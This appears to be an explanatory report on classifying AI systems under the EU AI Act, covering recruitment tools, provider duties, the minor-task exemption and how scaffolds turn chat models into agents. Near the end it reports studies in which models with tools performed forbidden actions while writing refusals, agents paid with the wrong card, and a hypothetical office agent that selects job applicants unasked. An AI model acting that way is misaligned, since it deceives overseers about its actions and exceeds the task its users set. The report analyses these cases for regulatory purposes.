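In CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg describes two ways a company can use the same chat assistant, which is built on a large language model. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators and companies.) The assistant's vendor follows the rules for general-purpose models and does not sell it as a high-risk system.

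In the first example, the company builds a recruitment tool on top of the assistant without changing the model. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general-purpose product a purpose listed in Annex III.

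In the second example, the company gives the assistant to all its employees, including the human resources (HR) department. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. The same doubt applies to a university where teachers use the assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions.

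The two recruitment examples differ in how much the company relies on the model's output when it decides whom to interview. Testing the model would not show this difference, since the same model can rank CVs equally well in both. A regulator could learn it only by looking at how the HR department works.

### Three ways to become a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties for someone else's system in three ways under Article 25(1) of the Act. The simplest is to put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that sells another firm's CV-ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, although the two firms can divide the duties differently by contract.

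A company also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the vendor anticipated them in its original conformity assessment.

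Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview but not the code or training data. Whether such a change requires a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the vendor defined the original one. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because a broad assessment costs them more at the start but spares their customers from repeating it later.

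The remaining route covers a company that changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr applies this rule to the CV-ranking tool. A company that builds such a tool and puts it into service under its own name also seems to fit the Act's ordinary definition of a provider, so it would probably have the same duties even without Article 25. In the case of the company-wide assistant, the company has built nothing, so it can become a provider only if it has changed the assistant's purpose.

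It is hard to say when a general-purpose assistant becomes a recruitment tool. The assistant has no original assessment to compare against, and a company writes no instructions or advertising when its recruiters start pasting in CVs. If the head of HR circulates a standard prompt for comparing applicants, the company has arguably given the assistant a new purpose, but if two recruiters start using it this way on their own initiative, it is hard to identify any decision by the company. Schnurr asks the AI Office for guidance on such gradual changes, and on agents that take up a high-risk task without anyone assigning it.

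### The Commission's draft on intended purpose

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, address part of the problem. They start from the vendor's description of the product. If the vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

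Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor cannot avoid this by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples, product positioning or general presentation promote that use. For example, if the terms forbid use in hiring but the vendor's website shows a recruiter asking the assistant to pick the best five applicants, the website would outweigh the terms. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across the sales material, contracts, instructions and technical documents.

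This affects who is responsible for the company-wide assistant. If the vendor has set no consistent limits, the assistant is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, and the vendor is its provider while the company is a deployer with lighter duties. The company cannot become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose, because that rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the vendor has properly excluded recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk when the company buys it, but the company risks becoming the provider if it uses the assistant to evaluate applicants.

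### Does the draft cover too much?

Read literally, the draft would make nearly every general-purpose assistant high-risk, because vendors advertise these products as useful for almost anything. A vendor that set no limits on use would have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and every other Annex III use its assistant could plausibly serve. That would be strange for a law whose drafters expected most AI systems to face no requirements.

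In a CERRE paper, Schnurr raises a similar concern about Article 25, though not about the draft guidelines. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for changing a system's purpose could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. CERRE says the views are the author's own, and the argument is reasonable whoever benefits, because a company that licenses an assistant for 5,000 employees can't easily know what each of them does with it.

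The Commission's draft also raises a legal difficulty because it uses foreseeability to help decide a system's intended purpose, while distinguishing that purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside it. Elsewhere, the draft says that a system for evaluating business tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person's offer. The two positions are compatible if the Commission means that a system's ability to perform a task counts only when the vendor also markets the system without limits. But the Act refers to uses that the provider has specified, and a court might not accept that a vendor specifies a use by failing to exclude it.

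Vendors can escape the rule by writing better exclusions, and most of them probably will. This would make their products' limits clearer, but it would also shift the work of compliance to customers, who usually know much less about the model. Article 25(2) normally obliges the original provider to help a new provider with information and technical access, but not if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that uses the assistant for hiring anyway could therefore have to complete a conformity assessment without the vendor's help. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to cooperate, contains no such exception, so it is uncertain how much an exclusion protects the vendor.

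The guidelines are non-binding and still in draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. By early December, there was no sign of that version or of the separate Article 25 guidelines the Commission says it is preparing, which should explain when a customer has changed a system's purpose. Companies still have some time, since the high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply until late 2027.

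### The exemption for minor tasks

Even if a system has a purpose on the Annex III list, its provider can exempt it under Article 6(3). The exemption is for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making a finished text clearer without changing its conclusion.
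- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

A system that meets one condition can be exempt even though some risk remains, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. The European Commission therefore wants the conditions read narrowly. It also assesses connected modules as a whole, so a vendor cannot split a ranking tool into small parts and exempt each one.

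The draft contains an unusually detailed list of recruitment examples. The table gives a selection.

| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants against a job description | High-risk | Its scores are a main input to the shortlist |
| Searches professional websites and CV databases for suitable people | High-risk | It decides whom the recruiter sees |
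| Gives applicants a risk score after a background check | High-risk | It profiles people, so no exemption is possible |
| Organises received CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Confirms with an official register that an applicant is a lawyer | Exempt | It reports a fact and flags problems for staff |
| Checks anonymised past hiring decisions for bias | Exempt | It plays no part in current decisions |
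| Suggests improvements to a job seeker's own CV | Not an Annex III use | The candidate controls it, outside the employer's process |

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not exempt a system. The European Commission says human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. This is sensible, because a recruiter with 800 applications and a ranked list will probably not read the bottom 700. In the draft's background-check example, a person formally reviews the results, but the system's output still heavily influences who advances.

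A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or ability to do a task. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without making a prediction or judgement about them. Profiling people other than the applicants also counts. For example, a system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption if it does so by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics.

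These rules help with the second CERRE example, though the Commission does not discuss it. If a recruiter asks the assistant which of three candidates has the most relevant experience, the answer evaluates the candidates' suitability for the job. That is probably profiling, and it is more than preparation. Under the draft, an evaluation counts if it appreciably influences the decision, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

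Converting a CV into a standard format is descriptive, and the Commission accepts it as preparatory. Summarising a CV is less clear-cut, because a language model that reduces four pages to five sentences has to choose what to leave out, and a recruiter who reads only the summary may never learn about an omitted qualification. In an example about visa files, the Commission allows the exemption only if the system does not hide documents or label them as more or less useful. By that standard, an assistant that summarises CVs selectively might not qualify. A recruiter could therefore move between an exempt task and a high-risk one by asking a different question in the same conversation.

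### Registering exempt systems

A provider that uses the exemption must still document why the system qualifies and register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. The documentation must describe the system's intended purpose, identify the condition that applies, and explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk and why it does not profile people. Authorities can ask for the documentation at any time.

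The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have deleted the registration duty for exempt systems. The legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council both restored it, with less information to submit. The Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

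Keeping the register was the right decision. Without it, an authority would have to rely on complaints or its own searches to find companies that had exempted themselves. The Commission also encourages customers to check the database before they buy. An employer could learn there that the vendor of its CV software considers the product a filing system, and avoid using it to choose whom to interview.

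However, the register has a large gap. It covers systems whose providers accept that the purpose is on the Annex III list and then claim an exemption. A vendor that excludes recruitment from its assistant's purpose believes the assistant was never on the list, so it has nothing to register. A company that doesn't realise its HR staff have started using the assistant to compare applicants won't register it either. The register will contain interview schedulers and CV filing systems, but may miss the general-purpose assistants that do more consequential work.

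If an authority disagrees with a provider's classification, Article 80 lets it evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. When the same company made the assistant and its underlying model, the AI Office generally does this job, because the Omnibus gave it exclusive responsibility for most such systems. These checks come after the provider has made its own decision, and no authority has to approve an exemption first.

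### How companies classify themselves

In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI examined 106 business uses of AI and could not clearly assign about 40% of them to one of the Act's risk categories. Its researchers worked from a draft of the Act, without the detailed examples that the Commission has since published, so the share should be lower today. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify than the defined uses they examined, because someone first has to decide what its use is.

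*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes how two firms classified their own products. One, an unnamed IT company, sells a platform for chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Customers use the chatbots to ask general questions and search their internal documents. The company writes the prompts, connects the documents and sells the platform under a new name, but does not retrain the model.

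The IT company decided that it was a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a firm that builds a system around an AI model. It did not consider itself the provider of a general-purpose model, because its changes were too limited to alter the model's risk significantly. It also did not consider its system high-risk, because it had excluded high-risk uses in its policy and restricted them by technical means. It still chose to keep technical documentation as a precaution. An employee of Trail, the compliance firm that advised the company, co-wrote the article describing this case.

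The technical restrictions make this classification fairly convincing. The article appeared six months before the Commission's draft, under which a usage policy alone would not be enough. A platform that actually blocks certain uses has a better claim to a limited purpose. The claim's success would also depend on the company's advertising, which Endal and colleagues do not discuss.

The other firm is Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells banks, insurers and private equity firms a platform for AI agents, which they use for investment research, due diligence and checks on clients' identities. Unique AI obtained a legal opinion from the law firm Walder Wyss and considers itself a distributor, at least when it hosts and runs the software separately for each client, which is the arrangement most clients choose. Under the Act, a distributor is a firm in the supply chain, other than the provider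 or importer, that makes a system available. The reasoning is that Unique AI builds on existing products from Microsoft and OpenAI and does not alter the language model. It adds prompt chains, document search and a function that turns questions into database queries. It also excludes high-risk uses and does not train models on client data.

This is harder to accept. An unaltered language model is a good reason to say that Unique AI is not the provider of a new model, but it is weak evidence about who provides the system. A platform with its own agents, prompts and data connections looks like a new system. The IT company made similar additions to a model from the same supplier and concluded that it was a provider. The legal opinion may contain further reasons that Endal and colleagues do not report, such as contract terms that make each client the provider.

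The difference has limited consequences for now. If neither product is high-risk, the main duties at stake are the transparency rules, which apply to providers but not to distributors. Unique AI's view of the risk category is plausible for the uses described. The Commission's draft treats credit checks on companies as outside the high-risk list, along with money-laundering checks that a private firm makes to meet its own legal obligations. But Annex III does list assessing an individual's creditworthiness. If a bank used the platform for that, the exclusion in Unique AI's terms would matter a great deal, as would any evidence that its sales staff had suggested that use.

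### Predicted and observed avoidance

Neither firm appears to have acted in bad faith, but both had a financial reason to prefer the lighter category. Yew and colleagues studied how firms might act on such incentives. Their taxonomy of "avoision" includes only tactics that would make economic sense for a firm. They sorted these by whether the firm tries to stay outside the Act, qualify for an exemption or land in a less regulated category.

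The table separates the tactics that the researchers expect under the AI Act from the related conduct that they could point to.

| Aim | Predicted under the AI Act | Observed, mostly under other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the Act | Put a person or simple rule-based software between the AI and the decision, or run the AI abroad and send only a person's decision into the EU | Google argued in a US privacy case that an Illinois law did not cover processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case |
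| Use an exemption | Label commercial work as research, or release an "open" model that others can't practically use | Datasets meant only for research have ended up in commercial products |
| Reach a lighter category | Sell a specialised system as general-purpose, choose tests that hide a model's abilities, or define the intended use very narrowly | Companies already offer "general-purpose" AI products for education. Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, had to inform pupils about their data |

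The education products are the only observed case that directly concerns the AI Act's categories. Yew and colleagues say only that the tactic "may already be happening". A company can sincerely describe its model as general-purpose and also sell it to schools, so the product descriptions alone do not show whether the company chose the label to avoid regulation.

Yew and colleagues' one example from recruitment is Workday, which sells hiring software. Workday proposed AI policies that would apply only if AI was a "controlling" factor in a "consequential decision". The researchers suggest that this could let the company argue that software which merely gathers signals about candidates is not covered. Workday was trying to influence future rules, and their taxonomy otherwise leaves out such attempts, but the example indicates how much a system's coverage depends on a rule's wording. Under the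 Commission's draft, a system that appreciably influences a hiring decision can be high-risk even if it doesn't control that decision.

The draft would block several of the predicted tactics in recruitment. Adding a human reviewer or dividing a tool into modules would not change its category, and calling it general-purpose could make it high-risk. The exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

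The draft lets a provider define its intended uses narrowly and gives it a reason to. A vendor that consistently excludes recruitment from its intended uses avoids the high-risk category, even if many of its customers use the assistant to compare applicants. Yew and colleagues recommend independent risk assessments to counter self-serving classifications. An independent assessor could easily check whether the vendor's documents are consistent. Finding out how customers use the product is much harder because, as CERRE notes, a vendor that serves many customers through an API may be unable to monitor them.

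## A chat assistant becomes an agent

In the recruitment examples, someone decided to ask an assistant about applicants. An assistant that can plan and use tools might start evaluating applicants while doing another task, without anyone asking it to. Developers can turn a chat model into such an agent with ordinary software and no retraining, so the change would not trigger a review that depends on training compute.

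### What the scaffold adds

A chat model takes in text and produces text. If a manager types "sort out my interviews for Thursday", the model can draft an invitation, but the manager has to send it. For the model to book the interviews itself, a developer has to build a scaffold around it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model carry out agentic tasks.

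Most scaffolds are built around a planning loop. The scaffold sends the model the manager's request, with instructions to work towards the goal step by step. The model replies with a next step, the scaffold carries it out and sends back the result, and the model proposes another. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two loops that the research organisation uses to test agents. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

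The model acts through tool calls. The developer gives it a list of tools, such as "read calendar" or "send email", and explains what information each one needs. To check Thursday's appointments, the model writes the name of the calendar tool and the date in a fixed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the calendar program and adds the result to the conversation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats this use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

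An agent also needs a memory, because the model has no record of its earlier steps except what the scaffold sends it each time. The scaffold keeps a record of the conversation and may save notes for later sessions. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so the scaffold has to shorten the record. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model once the text passed 130,000 tokens.

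Permissions determine which tool calls the scaffold will carry out. The scaffold might let the agent read the calendar freely, require the manager's approval before sending an email, and block all deletions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a draft European cybersecurity standard that would let an example email assistant read messages but not send or delete them. The paper recommends enforcing such limits outside the model. A model may disregard an instruction in its prompt, but it can't delete an email if the scaffold has no working delete function.

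Finally, someone has to give the agent the accounts and passwords it needs to connect to outside systems. An email tool that is harmless with a test account can do a lot of damage with the managing director's account.

All of this is code, text and account settings, so a company could run the chat assistant and the agent from the same copy of the weights at the same time. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list other additions that don't change the weights, such as ready-made guides to particular kinds of task, calls to other models, and taking the most common of several answers. They also note that a company can train its model inside its own scaffold to make the two work better together. An agent from a large AI company may therefore involve some retraining, but it doesn't have to.

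### The same model in different scaffolds

Scaffolding can substitute for training. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that some techniques applied after the main training run, including scaffolding, improved performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues, who summarise that work, note that scaffolds have since become much more complex. A firm that achieved such a gain through scaffolding alone would have no training compute to count under the EU's one-third rule.

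The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a more recent project led from Princeton University, runs many current models through the same testing software. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds made for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software repairs and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent is given the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to get the code running and report a particular result.

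Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in that benchmark and found a much larger difference between scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, solved 37 of 39 tasks (94.9%) in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but only 20 (51.3%) at the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent, the scaffold made for the benchmark.

In the logs, GPT-5.4 read the answer off a picture of a chart in 1% of runs with Codex CLI and 56% with CORE-Agent. Across the models tested, reading charts worked well after the code had run cleanly, but agents that did it after abandoning the original code were right only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these failures.

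Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and only 36 in Anthropic's own Claude Code, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad scaffold. That difference is too small to mean much with 39 tasks, and the reasoning settings also differed. The gap for GPT-5.4 is too large to be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but it solved 12 of the 39 in only one of them. An assessor who tested it in one scaffold would have predicted its total in the other correctly but misjudged which tasks it could do there.

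METR found much smaller effects when it tested whether commercial scaffolds would do better than its own simple ones. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. It compared its ReAct scaffold with Claude Code on Opus 4.5, and its Triframe scaffold with Codex on GPT-5, then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

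One possible reason is that people normally use the commercial scaffolds interactively, while METR's agents work unattended. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. The results also suggest that the choice between competent scaffolds matters less than avoiding a bad match between model and scaffold.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median spread of 15.6 percentage points between scaffolds for the same model on that benchmark's public leaderboard. This is not a controlled comparison, because developers choose what to submit. Repeated entries of the same model and scaffold also differed by a median of 5.4 points.

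Sources disagree on whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. If they do, the problem will shrink over time. Epoch AI thinks scaffolds have the greatest effect on weaker models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same but found otherwise in a controlled comparison. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by up to 28 points.

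All these studies compare one agent with another, so they probably understate the effect of turning a chat model into an agent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many scaffolds would look far more impressive if compared with a version without tools. A chat model that can't run code would solve very few CORE-Bench tasks.

### More computation at run time

A company can also make an agent more capable by letting it work for longer. Each step uses tokens, and whoever runs the agent limits how many it may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied this limit on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, the estimated task length rose to about 14 hours.

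Longer tasks need more tokens, so testing an agent with a low token limit understates its ability on the tasks that matter most for risk. One of AISI's exercises is a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to work through. No model completed it until the token limit was raised to at least 30 million.

The gains were much smaller in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five further benchmarks, using the same basic scaffold throughout. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the usual published limit.

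| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
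| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because testers already use high token limits for them. AISI puts their gain at about 25% when it is measured from 1 million tokens instead. HealthBench's usual limit is very low, but the models did no better with a higher one. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. A model that gives medical advice usually has no such way to check its work.

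The test conditions were also generous. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which most users couldn't provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. The cybersecurity agents also learned when they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because someone who breaks into a computer can generally see that it worked.

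More reasoning effort does not always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings on an earlier generation of models and found that the higher setting did no better in 21 of 36 cases.

The EU's compute rules for modifiers do not cover any of this, because they count only training compute. Counting run-time compute as well would make almost no difference. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to process a token, so running Kimi K2.5, with its 32 billion active parameters, for 50 million tokens takes roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than two millionths of the estimated threshold for modifying the same model. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a budget of 50 million tokens was enough to raise an agent's time horizon from two hours to fourteen.

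### Whether safety results carry over

AI companies usually test the safety of a model by sending it questions and grading the replies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether such results hold once the model is inside a scaffold. The study tested six leading models for bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and needless refusal, first directly and then in three scaffolds.

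On average, two of the scaffolds left measured safety almost unchanged. The third, which splits a task into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it. Some of this drop came from the test itself, because the scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them up. Gringras found that changing a question's format alters the scores even without a scaffold. The averages also hid large differences between models. On the same questions in the same scaffold, one model became considerably more likely to flatter the user and another considerably less.

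Gringras concludes that a model needs testing in each configuration people will use. The results support this, although one of the six models helped build the testing software, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work. A bigger limitation is that the models were still answering test questions and had no opportunity to do anything harmful with a tool.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how models respond to identical requests with and without tools. Models that refused in plain conversation sometimes carried out the forbidden action when they had tools. In some cases they did so while writing a refusal, which is all a chat test would have recorded.

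Ordinary performance tests can miss harmful actions too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details in a failed attempt. In their logs, they found agents that had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. To place an agent in a risk category, an assessor would need to know what it did when it failed as well as how often it succeeded.

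### The agent nobody assigned to recruitment

Suppose the manager forgets to attach a shortlist, and the agent finds six free slots in Thursday's calendar and forty applications in the inbox. It reads the CVs, picks the six applicants who seem most suitable and sends them invitations. The manager asked only for help with a calendar, but a product built to select applicants this way would be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act.

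CERRE describes the same problem in general terms. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant adds tool use, planning and reasoning, and a customer connects it to systems across its organisation. The agent may then contribute to high-risk purposes even though no one deployed it for them.

Article 25 passes a provider's duties to firms that rebrand, modify or repurpose a system. It fits this case badly because each of these triggers requires someone to act. Nobody rebranded or modified a high-risk system here. The remaining trigger is a change of intended purpose, but the provider specifies that purpose, so an agent can't change it by its own actions. CERRE concludes that the provision is not well suited to systems whose real purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a deliberate choice to deploy them.

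The test for substantial modification doesn't help either, because it compares a change with the system's initial conformity assessment, and a general-purpose assistant outside the high-risk tier doesn't have one.

A regulator could argue that the employer changed the agent's purpose by giving it access to a mailbox that contains job applications. That would make the employer responsible for a risk it could have prevented. But most companies receive some job applications by email, so nearly every firm with an office agent could become the provider of a recruitment system.

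The alternative is to hold the vendor responsible. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 partly do this by treating high-risk uses as part of a general product's purpose unless the vendor consistently excludes them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly advises vendors of general agent platforms either to restrict the purpose both by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest tier that their customers might foreseeably need. A vendor that does neither risks becoming responsible when a customer uses the platform for something high-risk.

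Technical restrictions matter more for agents than for chat assistants. A ban on recruitment uses in the terms of service may persuade a user not to paste in CVs, but it doesn't stop an agent from opening an attachment. A vendor can block access to recruitment databases fairly easily, but blocking every CV that arrives by email is harder because the agent has to open the message to find out what it contains. If the vendor has made a reasonable attempt to prevent recruitment uses and the agent selects applicants anyway, it is unclear who the provider of the resulting recruitment system is. CERRE suggests that further guidance may be needed.

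### Linked agents as one system

Companies often connect several agents. One might summarise CVs, another compare the summaries with the job description and a third send invitations. Considered separately, the summariser might qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, and the agent that sends invitations might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

The Commission's draft guidelines rule out this kind of separate treatment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. All three recruitment agents would therefore be part of a single high-risk system.

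This is a sensible rule, particularly because it covers what the agents produce together. A regulator can point to that output even if each vendor makes only modest claims about its own product.

The rule works less well when nobody planned the combination. Arthur Cox notes that a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market. If an employer connects three agents from three vendors, the combined system exists only after all three have gone on sale. The employer would probably count as its provider, like the company in CERRE's example that builds a ranking tool on top of a chat assistant. But some agents find and call other agents as they work. The combination may then last a few minutes, and no person has chosen it.

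Treating linked systems as one also doesn't settle what happens when one of them changes. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own conformity assessment. System A estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the threshold for raising an alarm after surgery. System D uses C's output in managing beds and discharges.

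The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared the change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors validated. C could start to miss patients who are getting worse, even though C itself has not changed. All the systems in this example were already high-risk, so their category stays the same. The Act has no clear rule on whether an approved update to one system can amount to a substantial modification of the chain, or on who would have to notice.

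### Changes while an agent is running

The hospital's problem begins with a released update, but an agent can also change without one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", covers in-context learning, memory accumulation and adjustment to feedback.

In-context learning means a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. If shown three CVs of successful employees by the manager, the agent may look for similar people for the rest of the session. Accumulated memory lasts longer. The agent might save a note that the manager preferred an applicant who could start immediately, and apply that preference to every later vacancy. Adjustment to feedback happens within a task, for example when an applicant doesn't answer an email and the agent sends a text message or invites somebody else.

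Each of these can affect who gets an interview. None of them changes the weights or the version number, and they are much of the reason for using an agent. A provider can anticipate some of this in the initial assessment, for example by stating that the agent will remember users' preferences about meeting times. That statement would not cover remembering their preferences about applicants. The law has to distinguish adaptation that the provider anticipated from substantial modification, and a single notes file kept by an agent can contain both.

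The paper concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. This applies only to untraceable drift, and a provider that logs every tool call and keeps old versions of the agent's memory can reconstruct much of what changed. But a log of what the agent did doesn't necessarily explain why it now prefers different applicants.

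The underlying model may also change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies that host models replace the weights behind the same online address without notice. A firm could therefore keep its prompts, tools and permissions unchanged and still be running a different agent from the one it tested.

### Can existing law absorb agents?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the AI Act already covers agents in principle. The Act doesn't define agents, which the paper describes as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems by function so that the law doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Agents meet every part of the Act's general definition of an AI system, which includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments".

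On this view, an agent's duties depend on the work it does. The paper sorts agents into nine groups by occupation, such as customer service, recruitment and IT operations, and finds that the same design can carry very different duties. An agent that screens CVs has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties. Agents can also affect how the Act treats the underlying model, since the AI Office has confirmed that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a general-purpose model as having systemic risk.

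Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act but think that its approach suits them poorly. They argue that the approach tacitly assumes that regulators can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to a clearly identifiable firm. The hospital chain and the accidental recruiter show how each of these assumptions can fail.

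They also object to the high-risk requirements themselves. The Act requires accuracy, consistency and robustness, which they consider poor measures of whether an agent does its job reliably over many steps. It also requires human oversight, although agents are attractive mainly because they need little of it. They find that the Act has relatively little on malicious use, although the separate code of practice for general-purpose models is much stricter. Enforcement is also difficult, because agents blur the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office, and governments struggle to pay for the technical staff they would need.

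Anthropic's vending machine experiment supports the objection about boundaries. After early losses, Anthropic improved the model and added a second agent to act as chief executive, and the business did substantially better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost money at the Wall Street Journal. Testers who evaluated the complete agent, with all its tools, only in Anthropic's offices would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

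The two papers disagree less than this may suggest. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* criticised the lack of AI Office guidance specifically on agents, and quoted a warning from The Future Society, a think tank, that the technical standards would probably not deal fully with agents' risks. Two of the three people who wrote *Regulating AI Agents* work at The Future Society, so the warning is not entirely independent of that paper. The draft guidelines on linked agents have since filled a small part of the gap in guidance.

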